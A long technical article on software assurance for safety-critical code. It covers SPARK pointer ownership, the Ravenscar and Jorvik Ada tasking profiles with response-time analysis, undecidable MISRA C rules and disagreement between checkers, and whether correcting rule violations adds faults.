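```ada
procedure Set_All_To_Zero (X : in out List)
  with Post => All_Zero (X)
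is
   Y : access Cell := X;   --  Y borrows the list
begin
   while Y /= null loop
      Y.Data := 0;
      Y := Y.Next;
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (if All_Zero (At_End (Y)) then All_Zero (At_End (X)));
   end loop;
end Set_All_To_Zero;
```

The invariant is that if the remaining cells all end up as zero, the whole list will too. It holds after the first pass because the program has set the first cell to zero and can't change it again through `Y`. It holds after each later pass for the same reason, with one more cell set to zero. When the loop stops, `Y` is empty, so no cells remain and the whole list must be zero. Dross and Kanig's version needed three invariants and a counter because its specification referred to elements by their position.

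These rules exclude some data structures. In a doubly linked list, most cells have two pointers to them, which ownership forbids. The rules also prevent a loop from keeping a stack of places to return to, a technique used in many tree algorithms.

### What does the wider subset cost?

The Skein figures suggest that the redesign reduced annotation effort for programs without pointers, which need no pledges. For programs with pointers, Dross and Kanig describe the extra work as "nonnegligible" but acceptable. They based this on six small examples of their own, because existing SPARK programs had no pointers and existing Ada programs usually broke the ownership rules. Since Dross and Kanig are among the tool's developers, these examples do not show how much work a large program would take another team.

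Most of the effort in difficult proofs may have little to do with pointers. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* describes a library of red-black trees (a kind of balanced search tree) that did not allocate memory dynamically. Its contracts were twice as long as its code. The ghost code, which only helps the proof and does not run in the finished program, was five times as long as the code. The article also describes such proofs as fragile, since a small change to the code or the tool can stop a prover from finding a proof.

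Pointers should add little to prover time, because ownership lets GNATprove treat a pointer as a value that may be missing. The main extra work is checking that the pointer isn't null each time the program follows it. The published timings don't test this. According to AdaCore's *SPARK 20 Release Notes*, analysis of Skein fell from 216 seconds to 153 in the release that added pointers, but the gain came from analysing subprograms in parallel.

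The wider subset also relies on more of GNATprove being correct. If the ownership check missed an alias, the provers could prove false statements, as in `Add_One`, and the report would not show the problem. New features may also be released before all their checks are ready. SPARK's definition forbids memory leaks, for example, but release 20 did not check for them. Later releases can add missing checks. SPARK's library of data containers requires the programmer's equality test to be consistent, so that if `A` equals `B` then `B` equals `A`. GNATprove assumed this until release 24, which began to prove it.

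Before 2019, SPARK did not allow pointers, but programs still used them. A team that needed a linked list could write it in full Ada and give it a contract for the SPARK code to use, but GNATprove did not check the list against that contract. If the list is written in SPARK, GNATprove checks its code too, and the team relies on the ownership check instead of its own reviewers to find aliases. For a doubly linked list, the team still has to use full Ada and an unchecked contract.

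## How does the Ravenscar profile make concurrent programs analysable?

Like aliasing, a second task can change a variable without the code under analysis mentioning it. Each Ada task has its own sequence of statements and its own priority. On a single processor, the scheduler runs the highest-priority ready task and can interrupt a lower-priority one at almost any point. Suppose two tasks each add 1 to a counter that holds 7. If one interrupts the other between its read and its write, both write 8, and the program loses one addition.

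Ada's remedy is the protected object, which holds shared data and lets only one task at a time change it:

```ada
protected Mailbox with Priority => 15 is
   procedure Send (Item : in Integer);
   entry Receive (Item : out Integer);
private
   Value : Integer := 0;
   Full  : Boolean := False;
end Mailbox;

protected body Mailbox is
   procedure Send (Item : in Integer) is
   begin
      Value := Item;
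      Full  := True;
   end Send;

   entry Receive (Item : out Integer) when Full is
   begin
      Item := Value;
      Full := False;
   end Receive;
end Mailbox;
```

`Receive` is an entry, so it has a condition, called a barrier, after the word `when`. A task that calls `Receive` while `Full` is false waits until another task calls `Send`.

### Why is full Ada tasking hard to analyse?

Full Ada has many more ways for tasks to interact. In a rendezvous, two tasks meet at an agreed point and exchange data. A select statement lets a task wait for several events at once, or give up after a time limit. Tasks can also create other tasks, abort them and change their priorities.

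To show that a task always meets its deadline, an analyst must know which other tasks exist, how often they run and how long they can delay it. A program that creates a task for each incoming message has no fixed list of tasks. If several tasks can queue for the same entry, each one's wait depends on how many are ahead of it. Burns and colleagues consider timing analysis infeasible for programs that use all these features freely.

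The analyst also has to rule out deadlock, where tasks block each other permanently. Suppose task A enters protected object X and then needs Y, while task B enters Y and then needs X. If B interrupts A after A has entered X but before it enters Y, each will hold what the other needs. A tester might never see this, because it depends on exactly when B interrupts.

### What does the profile forbid?

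The profile has changed little since the 1997 workshop at Ravenscar. A follow-up workshop in 1999 added suspension objects, simple on/off flags that one task can wait for. The profile then became part of the Ada standard in the language's 2005 revision, as *Real-Time Parallel Programming* (2023) records. A programmer turns it on with one line, `pragma Profile (Ravenscar);`. In the Ada Reference Manual's *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*, that line stands for three settings and 26 restrictions, of which these matter most:

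| Restriction | What the analyst gains |
|---|---|
| The program creates all its tasks at start-up, and none may end | A complete list of tasks, with known memory needs |
| The program can't change a task's assigned priority | Certainty about which task can interrupt which |
| No rendezvous and no select statements | Only two ways to wait for another task: a protected entry or a suspension object |
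| No relative delays | Start times that don't depend on interruptions |
| One entry per protected object, with at most one task waiting | No queues, and no choice about which task goes first |
| A barrier must be a constant or a single Boolean variable | A barrier test that takes a fixed time and has no side effects |
| No aborting of tasks | No need to consider a task stopping halfway through its work |

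The ban on relative delays is the least obvious of these. Suppose a task calculates that its next run is due in 40 milliseconds, but a higher-priority task interrupts it for 5 milliseconds before it can start a 40-millisecond delay. It will then wake 5 milliseconds late. Ravenscar programs use `delay until` with a clock time instead, so the interruption doesn't change the wake-up time.

The restrictions also shrink the run-time library, the code the compiler's supplier provides to manage tasks. Burns and colleagues say suppliers would find it very hard to certify a library that supports all of Ada's tasking features to the highest integrity levels.

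### How do priority ceilings prevent deadlock?

Under the profile, every protected object has a ceiling priority at least as high as that of any task that uses it, and a task runs at that priority while it is inside the object. In the deadlock example, A and B both use X and Y, so each object's ceiling is at least as high as both tasks' priorities. When A enters X, A's priority rises to X's ceiling, so B can't interrupt A and enter Y before A has finished with both objects.

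This works only if A can't wait inside X, because B could run while A waited. Ada treats such a wait as an error, and the profile requires the program to raise an exception if it happens. On one processor, the priority ceiling then provides mutual exclusion, so the program needs no separate lock.

Ceilings also limit priority inversion, where a low-priority task holds up a high-priority one. Without them, medium-priority tasks could repeatedly interrupt a low-priority task while it is using an object that a high-priority task needs. With a ceiling, the low-priority task finishes using the object before the medium-priority tasks can run. A ceiling that is higher than necessary is safe, but it delays tasks that never use the object.

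The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that wait for each other's signals. If tasks A and B each wait for the other's signal before sending their own, neither will ever run again, and no rule of the profile forbids this. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2025) defines a "blocked" task as one waiting for a shared resource and a "suspended" task as one waiting for a time or an event, and ceilings deal only with blocking. Burns and colleagues suggest model checking, an exhaustive search of the states a program can reach, for projects that need more assurance about how their tasks interact.

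### Will every task meet its deadline?

Response-time analysis calculates the longest time a task can take to finish after it becomes ready. Each task has a worst-case execution time `C` and a period `T`, the time between its releases. For a task that responds to events, `T` is the shortest possible gap between them. The response time `R` is the task's own execution time plus the time that higher-priority tasks can take from it:

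```text
R = C + sum, over each higher-priority task j, of ceil(R / Tj) × Cj
```

`ceil` rounds up to a whole number, so `ceil(R / Tj)` is the greatest number of times that task `j` can start during `R`. Because `R` appears on both sides of the equation, the analyst starts with `R = C` and recalculates until `R` stops changing or exceeds the deadline.

Take three tasks with (`C`, `T`) of (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 12) milliseconds, listed from highest to lowest priority. Each must finish before its next release. The first task always finishes within 1 millisecond and the second within 3. The calculation for the third is:

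| Current estimate | Time taken by first task | Time taken by second task | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 2 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 × 1 | 1 × 2 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

The estimate stops at 10 milliseconds, so the third task meets its deadline of 12.

A simpler test adds up the share of processor time that each task uses. Here the total is 1/4 + 2/6 + 3/12, or about 83%. Three such tasks are guaranteed to meet their deadlines if the total is at most 78%, so this set fails the test, although response-time analysis shows that it meets every deadline. Burns and colleagues call the test "necessary but not sufficient", but it is sufficient and not necessary, since a set of tasks can fail it and still meet every deadline.

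These calculations assume the tasks share no data. If they do, the analyst adds a blocking term `B`, the longest time a lower-priority task can delay the task being analysed. Suppose the first and third tasks share a protected object, and the third can spend 1 millisecond inside it. The second task's response time then rises from 3 milliseconds to 4, even though it never uses the object, because the third task runs at the ceiling priority while inside. If the third task stayed inside for 3 milliseconds, the second could take 7 and miss its deadline of 6. Programmers therefore have a strong reason to keep the code inside protected objects short.

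### What does the compiler leave unchecked?

A compiler can reject a select statement, but some violations may appear only when the program runs. For example, a task may call an entry while another task is already waiting on it, or call a protected object whose ceiling is lower than the task's own priority. Either mistake raises an exception, and an unhandled exception can end a task silently while the rest of the program keeps running. An acceptance gate that only compiled the code under the profile would accept such programs.

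The profile also doesn't require any tool to detect variables that tasks share without protection. SPARK, however, lets only one task, or the operations of one protected object, use each ordinary variable, so two tasks can't change it at the same time, according to AdaCore's *Tasks and Synchronization*. SPARK also requires the program to finish initialising before any task starts. AdaCore says GNATprove detects incorrect ceilings as well.

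Even with protected data, a prover can't treat a task as an ordinary sequential program. A task that writes 5 to a protected object and reads it back may get a different number, because another task may have changed it in between. Burns and colleagues recommend treating such data like input from an external device, which can change at any time. The prover can then analyse each task separately, but it can't prove that a shared value is still what the task last wrote.

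### What do programmers lose?

Ravenscar allows only one entry per protected object, so programmers have to rebuild some common designs from simpler parts. A typical buffer has one entry for adding an item, which waits while the buffer is full, and another for removing one, which waits while it is empty. Burns and colleagues instead use a protected object with no entries and two suspension objects, `Non_Full` and `Non_Empty`. A consumer tries to take an item and, if there is none, waits for `Non_Empty` and tries once more.

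The published code contains a mistake. A suspension object stays true until a task waits for it. If a producer adds an item, which sets `Non_Empty` to true, and a consumer takes the item without having to wait, `Non_Empty` stays true. When the consumer returns to the empty buffer, its first attempt to take an item fails, its wait ends at once, and its second attempt fails too. According to a comment in the code, the second attempt must succeed, so the program doesn't check the result, and the consumer carries on without a valid item. Retrying in a loop would fix this. The original two-entry buffer can't fail this way, because Ada tests the barrier again before it lets a waiting task in.

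Timeouts are also harder to write. In full Ada, a seven-line select statement calls an entry and gives up at a set time. The guide's Ravenscar version needs an extra task, an extra protected object and more code in the original object. The extra task keeps running after a call succeeds, so it can end a later call too early if the program makes that call before the first time limit passes. The task also has more than one triggering event, whereas the usual timing analysis requires exactly one per task.

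AdaCore, which sells Ada compilers, acknowledges this kind of drawback in *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021). A workaround moves complexity from the run-time library into the application, where the project's engineers have to analyse it. AdaCore advises against using the profile for programs that can't reasonably fit it.

### What does Jorvik relax?

AdaCore developed a less strict profile in 2016, and Ada 2022 includes it under the name Jorvik. Jorvik drops six of Ravenscar's restrictions and loosens a seventh. Protected objects can have several entries, and several tasks can queue for each one. Barriers can contain simple expressions such as `Count > 0`, as long as they can't raise exceptions or have side effects. Programmers can therefore write the buffer with two entries again. Jorvik also allows relative delays, but it still bans select statements,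 so timeouts remain awkward.

Queues add run-time overhead under Jorvik. When a task finishes changing a protected object, the run-time library has to test every barrier and may find several waiting tasks that can now proceed. The task that made the change carries out their operations on the object before leaving it. Ruiz, Gingold and colleagues (2017), in *A New Profile Based on Ravenscar*, compared the two profiles on a set of Ravenscar benchmarks from the European Space Agency. Calling an entry took 54% longer under the new profile when the barrier was open and 25% longer when it was closed. The researchers, who work for AdaCore, consider the overhead acceptable and note that going from two instructions to three would already be a 50% increase.

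Engineers can still analyse response times under Jorvik, but the blocking term grows, since a low-priority task may now do work for every task in the queues. By default, the analyst has to assume that all the other tasks might be waiting. Programmers can reduce the blocking term by setting a maximum queue length for each entry.

Jorvik lacks some of the simplicity that the strictest reviews rely on. Its run-time library is larger, so there is more to certify, and the profile lets the compiler allocate memory without the programmer asking for it. AdaCore recommends Ravenscar for systems that need certification or formal safety analysis. Since SPARK accepts both profiles, a clean GNATprove report doesn't show which one a program follows.

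### Multicore processors and execution times

The ceiling argument holds only on a single processor. With two cores, A can be inside X on one while B is inside Y on the other, and raising A's priority doesn't stop B. The program then needs real locks, and the analysis has to include the time tasks spend waiting for them.

On a multicore processor, Ravenscar fixes each task to a core so that engineers can analyse each core's tasks separately. All tasks run on the same core unless the programmer assigns them elsewhere. The single-processor results still apply to tasks that share data only within their core, but not to tasks that share data across cores. The Ada Reference Manual warns that "many guarantees of single CPU scheduling no longer apply" when a program uses several CPUs. *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols* (2019), a survey of the field, cites research that found Ada 2012's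 support for sharing data across cores still inadequate.

Response-time analysis also depends on worst-case execution times, which the profile doesn't supply. In the earlier example, if the first task sometimes took 2 milliseconds instead of 1, the estimates for the third task would rise from 3 to 7, 11 and then 13 milliseconds, exceeding its deadline. The first two tasks would still be on time, because an overrun mostly delays lower-priority tasks. Engineers get execution times by measurement, static analysis or both. Measurements can miss the slowest path through the code. Engineers also have to add the time for switching tasks, managing delays and handling interrupts. Burns and colleagues note that the Ada standard doesn't require suppliers to document all of these overheads.

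A Ravenscar program can measure how long its tasks run, but the profile excludes the Ada timers that would let it respond when a task exceeds its time limit. This keeps the run-time library simple, but makes it harder for a program to recover from a wrong estimate of how long a task will run.

The published guidance offers little evidence of how well the calculated limits hold in practice. AdaCore calls Ravenscar "widely used" but doesn't name any systems in its article on Jorvik. The extended example in the guide by Burns and colleagues is an invented four-task application. Its table of timing data leaves execution and response times blank because they depend on the processor.

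## Which MISRA C rules can a tool check, and do the tools agree?

Ada compilers enforce most of the Ravenscar profile, but MISRA C is a document in English, and each toolmaker has to write its own checker from it. Projects depend on these checkers, because in 2004 MISRA removed the option of using its rules without a tool. Two checkers can give different reports on the same code, and there are some rules that no tool can fully check.

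### How has the list of rules changed?

The table follows MISRA's own history of the editions, with rule counts from other sources.

| Edition | Size | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 127 rules | First edition, for cars |
| 2004 | 141 rules | 15 rules withdrawn and 29 added; aimed at critical systems in any industry |
| 2012 (published March 2013) | 143 rules, plus directives | Covers the 1999 version of C; labels each rule as decidable or undecidable |
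| 2023 | 221 guidelines | Combines ten years of amendments; covers the 2011 and 2018 versions of C |
| 2025 | 223 guidelines | Four guidelines added and two deleted |

MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* give no total for the 2025 edition, so the latest figures come from companies that sell checkers, and these figures disagree. Perforce's page on MISRA C:2025 gives 221 guidelines for 2023 and 225 for 2025, while SciTools' list for MISRA C:2025 has 223. According to LDRA's article on MISRA C:2025, the new edition added four guidelines and deleted two, which makes 223. Perforce seems to have added the four without subtracting the two. LDRA also mentions one guideline that MISRA has kept in the document but no longer applies, so a count of 222 would be defensible.

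### Rules, directives and categories

Since 2012, MISRA has divided its guidelines into rules and directives. For a rule, the source code and the compiler's documented behaviour contain everything needed to judge compliance. A directive also depends on something else, such as a design document. For example, Directive 1.1 requires engineers to document and understand any implementation-defined behaviour that the program's output depends on. Each compiler's maker chooses and documents this behaviour, which includes the size of an integer. A tool can find code that relies on the size of an integer, but it can't check whether the engineers understood this.

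In *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) examined the 2012 edition of MISRA C with its amendments up to 2020, which had 158 rules and 17 directives. The researchers, two of whom belong to MISRA working groups, think MISRA put some guidelines in the wrong category. Rule 22.3, for example, forbids a program from opening the same file for reading and writing at the same time. Two names can refer to one file through a link on the disk, so the source code alone doesn't show whether a program complies.

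MISRA C also classes each guideline as mandatory, required or advisory. A project may never break a mandatory guideline, and may break a required one only with a deviation, which is a documented and approved exception. It should follow an advisory one as far as is reasonably practical. SciTools counts 22 mandatory, 154 required and 47 advisory guidelines in the 2025 edition.

A guideline's category describes how binding it is, and has little to do with how easily a tool can check it. For example, a tool can perfectly check the advisory rule "The goto statement should not be used", but no tool can perfectly check the mandatory rule against reading a local variable before setting it.

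### One file or the whole program?

A C compiler processes one translation unit (a source file and everything it includes) at a time. A checker can enforce some rules the same way. For the rule on `goto`, it only has to look for the keyword in each file.

Other rules, which MISRA labels "system", concern the whole program. *The Minefields of MISRA Coverage*, an article by GrammaTech, which makes the CodeSonar analyser, uses Rule 5.1 as an example. This rule requires names shared between files to be distinct, so the tool needs an exact list of the program's files and must compare the names in all of them. The tool may miss a clash if the list leaves out a file, or report one that doesn't exist if the list includes a file from another product. GrammaTech says that people who compile this list by hand routinely get it wrong.

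Some checkers cover only the rules that can be checked within a single translation unit. *A GCC-based checker for compliance with MISRA-C's single-translation-unit rules* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes one built on GCC, a widely used free compiler.

This distinction matters for an acceptance gate that examines only the changed file. Bagnara and colleagues point out that the rule on language extensions is the only undecidable rule in the 2012 edition that applies to single translation units. The other undecidable rules, which include most of the rules about memory errors, require analysis of the whole program.

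### What makes a rule undecidable?

A rule is decidable if an algorithm can check any program, always finish, and correctly report whether the program complies. A program complies only if it obeys the rule on every possible input. An undecidable rule may still be easy to check for a particular program. As a rule of thumb, Bagnara and colleagues consider a rule decidable if it depends only on what the compiler knows, such as types, names and syntax, and almost certainly undecidable if it depends on the values that variables hold or on whether the program reaches a certain line. By this test, 121 of MISRA's 158 rules were decidable and 37 were undecidable.

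Rule 12.2, one of the 37, applies to shifts such as `x << n`, which moves the bits of `x` to the left by `n` places. The count `n` must be at least 0 and less than the width of `x` in bits, so for a 32-bit `x` it can be at most 31. A larger count can cause undefined behaviour, as in the earlier example of shifting 1 by 32 places. To check this rule, a tool has to know which values `n` can take when the program runs.

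If a perfect checker for Rule 12.2 existed, it would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever finishes. Bagnara and colleagues set out the argument for division by zero, and it works in the same way for shifts. Suppose an engineer has such a checker and wants to know whether a program P finishes on a certain input. The engineer builds the input into P and replaces each shift in P with a function that returns 0 if the count is out of range. P can then no longer break the rule. The engineer gives the checker this program:

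```c
int main(void)
{
    uint32_t x = 1U;
    uint32_t n = 32U;

    run_p();       /* P, with its input built in */
    x = x << n;    /* reached only if P finishes */
    return 0;
}
```

The final shift breaks Rule 12.2, but only if the program reaches it. The checker would therefore report a violation if P finishes and none if P runs for ever.

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads a program's text and uses the tool to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, either answer is therefore wrong, so a perfect checker for Rule 12.2 can't exist.

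Strictly, this argument assumes unlimited memory. A real controller has finitely many states, so a tool could in theory check them all, but one kilobyte of memory already has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

### What can a tool do about doubtful cases?

A checker for Rule 12.2 can still settle many shifts. For the rest, its makers choose one of the policies described earlier. Suppose `x` has 32 bits, and `n` comes from a calculation that the tool can't follow:

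| Policy for doubtful cases | `x << 5U` | `x << 40U` | `x << n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report them all | No message | Violation | Violation |
| Report only certain violations | No message | Violation | No message |
| List them separately | No message | Violation | Possible violation |

Each of these tools could be working as its makers intended, but under the second policy a program can get a clean report even if `n` is sometimes 40.

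Tools with the same policy can also differ in how many cases they cannot decide. If the program tests `n < 32U` just before the shift, a tool that tracks values can determine that the shift is safe, while a simpler one may still warn.

Another option is to enforce a stricter rule that is easier to check. MISRA's ban on reading unset variables is undecidable, but a tool can easily check that every local variable gets a value in its declaration. This catches every violation of the original rule but also rejects some correct code. Programmers may not have to write the extra code, because recent versions of the GCC and Clang compilers can set such variables automatically, with little effect on speed.

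Bagnara and colleagues identify stricter substitutes of this kind for 25 of the 37 undecidable rules. The other 12 include the rule against moving a pointer outside its array, two rules on the sizes given to string and memory functions, the general ban on undefined behaviour, and Rule 12.2. The substitutes therefore help least with some of the errors most likely to corrupt memory.

A project can make Rule 12.2 easier to check by requiring programmers to write `x << (n & 31U)`. This keeps only the lowest five bits of `n`, so a tool can verify that the shift count is between 0 and 31 whatever the value of `n`. But if a mistake elsewhere sets `n` to 32, the program shifts by 0, and the mistake no longer produces a warning because the code complies with the rule.

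### Why "supported" does not mean "fully checked"

Vendors advertise how many MISRA guidelines their tools support. MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* claims support for 44 of the 51 undecidable rules. (The total has grown from 37, partly because later amendments added rules about threads, C's equivalent of Ada's tasks.) But a rule counts as supported even if the tool misses some violations, and MathWorks says that Polyspace finds only a subset of them for these rules.

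The 44 supported rules include all 37 on the list by Bagnara and colleagues, among them Rule 2.2, which bans dead code. MISRA defines dead code as any operation that runs but could be removed without changing what the program does. To prove that a program has none, someone would have to show, for every combination of its operations, that removing the combination would change the program's behaviour on some input. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the program. Bagnara and colleagues conclude that tools, tests and human reviewers cannot establish compliance with Rule 2.2, and they suggest replacing it with a directive to minimise dead code. A tool that supports the rule can therefore find only some of the dead code.

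Other vendors use the word in their own ways:

- Gimpel Software, which makes PC-lint, describes its support for the rule on unset variables as "partial" but gives Rule 12.2 a plain "yes", with a note that the rule is not decidable.
- SciTools lists Rule 2.2 as supported and marks it "(Partial)" in the same row. Its overall figure is 93% of guidelines.
- Qt claims that its checker covers "100% of the automatically testable rules", which depends on who decides what is automatically testable.
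- Klocwork lists no checker for Directive 1.1, on documenting and understanding implementation-defined behaviour. MathWorks lists the same directive as supported.

GrammaTech says that MISRA coverage has no widely accepted definition and that vendors can exaggerate it without penalty. The company claims to cover a rule only if there is a large overlap between what the rule forbids and what its checker finds, but it does not define "large".

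Percentages also give every rule the same weight. A tool could ignore Rule 1.3, the general ban on undefined behaviour, and still claim to cover over 99% of the 143 rules in the 2012 edition. Yet GrammaTech counts 230 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standards of 1990 and 1999, and 65 of them fall under no other MISRA rule. GrammaTech benefits from this argument because it sells an analyser built to find such errors, but the arithmetic is correct.

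### How much do the tools disagree?

The earliest measurement is S. Parker's 2001 comparison of MISRA C checkers. Hatton cites it as showing "very significant differences" between tools that checked the 1998 rules, but doesn't repeat any figures.

Hatton then compared the 1998 and 2004 editions using two tools, PC-lint and the Safer C toolset. Some rules were worded so ambiguously that he could configure the tools to check only about 80% of each edition. Within that 80%, he reports, the two tools produced "no surprises" on about 135,000 lines of commercial code. This suggests that unclear wording caused much of the disagreement Parker found. But Hatton published no rule-by-rule comparison, and two tools are more likely to agree when one person configures them to the same reading of the rules than when each uses its maker's settings.

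A public test suite would let customers measure the differences themselves. In a 2004 thread on MISRA's forum, *Best way of checking code is compliant* (petep and phaedsys, 2004), one poster explained that MISRA couldn't recommend tools, but that users would be able to test vendors' claims once the expected test suite arrived. In July 2007 MISRA released examples of compliant and non-compliant code for most of the rules. MISRA describes the examples as useful for evaluating checkers but warns that they are not a conformance test. A tool could handle every example correctly and still miss violations in a large program, where the relevant facts may be spread over many files.

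More recent comparisons of C analysers have not measured MISRA compliance. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* tested six analysers, five of them free, on 27 programs with 192 known security vulnerabilities. Individual tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining tools reduced this to between 30% and 69%, which shows that they found partly different vulnerabilities, but it raised the share of functions with warnings by 15 percentage points. Because these tools look for real faults, the figures don't give error rates for MISRA checkers.

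SqC's *Real-World Benchmark Results* (2026) show how much a total can depend on what a tool looks for. SqC checks code against CERT C, a different coding standard, and its developers ran it alongside two free analysers:

| Program | Lines of code | SqC | cppcheck | clang-tidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 402,321 | 129,035 | 1,181 | 135 |
| curl | 240,412 | 63,207 | 519 | 114 |
| hostap | 541,441 | 179,833 | 2,118 | 2,279 |

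SqC produced about 320 warnings per thousand lines of SQLite, and clang-tidy produced about 0.33. Most of that gap must come from the tools' different lists of checks, so it is weak evidence of which tool is more accurate. The ratio of warnings between tools also varies by codebase. Cppcheck gave nearly nine times as many warnings as clang-tidy on SQLite, but slightly fewer on hostap.

### Why do two checkers disagree about the same rule?

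None of these comparisons breaks down the differences by cause, but individual rules illustrate how each cause works. Undecidability explains cases like `x << n`, where one tool warns of a possible violation and another reports nothing. An engineer can settle such a case by reviewing the shift or proving that it complies with the rule.

Ambiguous wording is a separate problem, because it can leave tools in disagreement even when they know everything about the code. The following loop, adapted from an example by Bagnara and colleagues, sends the eight bits of a byte one at a time:

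```c
uint8_t selector = 0x01U;
for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
    send_bit(value & selector);
    selector <<= 1U;
}
```

On the eighth pass, the last line inside the loop changes `selector`, but the program never uses the result. Whether that makes it dead code depends on the meaning of "operation", which neither MISRA C nor the C standard defines. If an operation is a line of source code, the line isn't dead, because the first seven passes need it. If an operation is one execution of that line, the eighth execution is dead. "Dead code" also has a different meaning in the aviation standard DO-178C, which uses it for code that can't run at all. MISRA calls such code "unreachable" and has a separate rule for it. MISRA or the project has to decide what the rule means, because more powerful analysis can't resolve this kind of disagreement.

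Whether code obeys a MISRA C rule can depend on the compiler settings. If `x` is an `unsigned int`, the shift `x << 20U` obeys Rule 12.2 on a processor with 32-bit integers but breaks it on one with 16-bit integers. Two copies of the same tool will disagree about this line if one is set to the wrong integer size. Bagnara and colleagues count 119 implementation-defined behaviours in the 2018 C standard, and say that C code has no definite meaning until the compiler's choices are known.

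The same tool can also give different reports depending on how it is set up. In the "as You Code" version of Polyspace, MathWorks switches off one check on identifiers by default. AbsInt's *Compliance matrices for Astrée and RuleChecker* says that users can run RuleChecker, the company's MISRA tool, on its own for speed, or with the company's run-time error analyser, Astrée, for much greater precision.

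Tools also have bugs and gaps, even for decidable rules. Under Rule 12.1, programmers should make the order of operations clear, usually with brackets. The rule isn't among the 37 undecidable ones, yet Gimpel Software acknowledges that PC-lint gives both false positives and false negatives for it in unusual cases. Toolmakers correct such errors over time, so results can change between versions. The October 2002 version of Oakwood Computing's *The Toolset* changed how the tool treated three MISRA rules, according to its release notes.

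Finally, two tools may find the same problem but count it differently. MathWorks counts all identifiers that share their first 31 characters as one violation of the 1998 or 2004 rule on long names, to make the report easier to review. A tool that reported each name separately would give a higher total for the same code.

### What does "MISRA compliant according to tool X" mean?

MISRA doesn't accept a clean tool report as proof of compliance. According to MISRA (2020), a project can credibly claim compliance only if it developed the code under a disciplined process that meets MISRA's requirements, including those for handling deviations. MISRA has made this guidance mandatory for users of the later editions. Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification*, similarly argue that besides its list of guidelines, MISRA C calls for a documented process and for preventing errors instead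 of finding them afterwards.

By itself, the phrase means that one version of tool X, run with certain settings on certain files, reported no violations of the enabled guidelines. For decidable rules, this is good evidence that the code complies, provided that the tool has no relevant bugs and read the right files. For undecidable rules, the tool must also report every doubtful case.

A customer who receives such a claim should therefore ask for the MISRA edition, the list of active guidelines, the compiler settings and how the tool handles doubtful cases for each undecidable rule. The handling of doubtful cases matters most when the customer uses the tool to decide whether to accept code from an author they don't trust. For example, if the code contains `x << n` and nothing limits `n`, a tool that rejects doubtful cases will reject the code, but one that rejects only definite violations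 will accept it.

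## Does following MISRA C reduce faults?

A checker can show that a program follows MISRA's rules, but compliance improves safety only if compliant programs have fewer faults. Researchers have rarely measured whether they do. Hatton compared the 1998 and 2004 editions and concluded that strict compliance could increase the number of faults in a program.

### How could correcting violations add faults?

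Hatton separates warnings about genuine faults from irrelevant warnings, which he calls "false positives" and which have no measured link with failure. Many of the irrelevant warnings concern style, but others report breaches of rules such as the ban on `goto`, which might prevent failures, although nobody has measured whether it does.

Suppose a checker reports f genuine faults and g irrelevant warnings in every 1,000 lines, and programmers change the code in response to all of them. Each change has a probability p of introducing a new fault. The changes remove the f original faults but add p × (f + g) new ones, so the program gets worse if:

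```text
p × (f + g) > f,   or equivalently   f / g < p / (1 - p)
```

Hatton puts f, the number of genuine faults, at about 8. For the 2004 edition he found about 35 irrelevant warnings for each genuine one, which makes g, the number of irrelevant warnings, about 280. He takes p, the probability that a change introduces a fault, from a 1984 study of IBM software by Adams, in which about 15% of corrections introduced a new defect of similar severity. With these numbers, programmers would make 288 changes, removing 8 faults and introducing about 43. Nearly all of the 43 would come from changes to code that had no known fault. Compliance would reduce the number of faults only if p were below 8/288, or about 2.8%.

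Hatton counted the warnings in the same 135,000 lines on which he compared the two editions. The lines come from seven packages, including an engine management system, a television set-top box and a satellite communication system. The figure of 8 faults is an average from his earlier measurements of commercial C, not a count from these packages, and he assumed that MISRA's rules would catch all of them. He also left out the rules that were too ambiguous to set up, which would have produced more warnings. Both choices favour MISRA C.

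Other simplifications bias the model against MISRA C. It gives every correction the same risk, whether a programmer adds a pair of brackets or rewrites a function. It also leaves out later testing. Adams studied fixes to software that customers were already using, whereas a team that corrects violations before testing has a chance to catch its own mistakes.

### Is 15% the right risk for a rule fix?

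To repair a failure in a released product, a programmer must find the cause and often has to change the program's logic. Many fixes for rule violations are much smaller. For example, the assignment `float32 = 1.5;` breaks a rule in MISRA C:2004 because C gives the constant 1.5 the type `double`, and writing `1.5F` fixes it.

Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, measured the risk of small changes in a 5ESS telephone switch subsystem of nearly 2 million lines, mostly in C. They counted a change as an error if a later bug fix altered the same lines. Fewer than 4% of one-line changes were errors. The risk was about 5% for modifying a line and 2% for inserting one. But nearly 40% of bug fixes introduced another bug, far above Adams's figure. Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, puts that share at only about 7%, so even the risk of an ordinary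 bug fix is uncertain.

The result of Hatton's calculation depends heavily on which of these values is right:

| Value of p | Source | Faults per 1,000 lines after correction (8 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Adams, repairs to IBM software | 43 |
| 7% | Jones, bug repairs | 20 |
| 5% | Purushothaman and Perry, modifying one line | 14 |
| 2% | Purushothaman and Perry, inserting one line | 6 |

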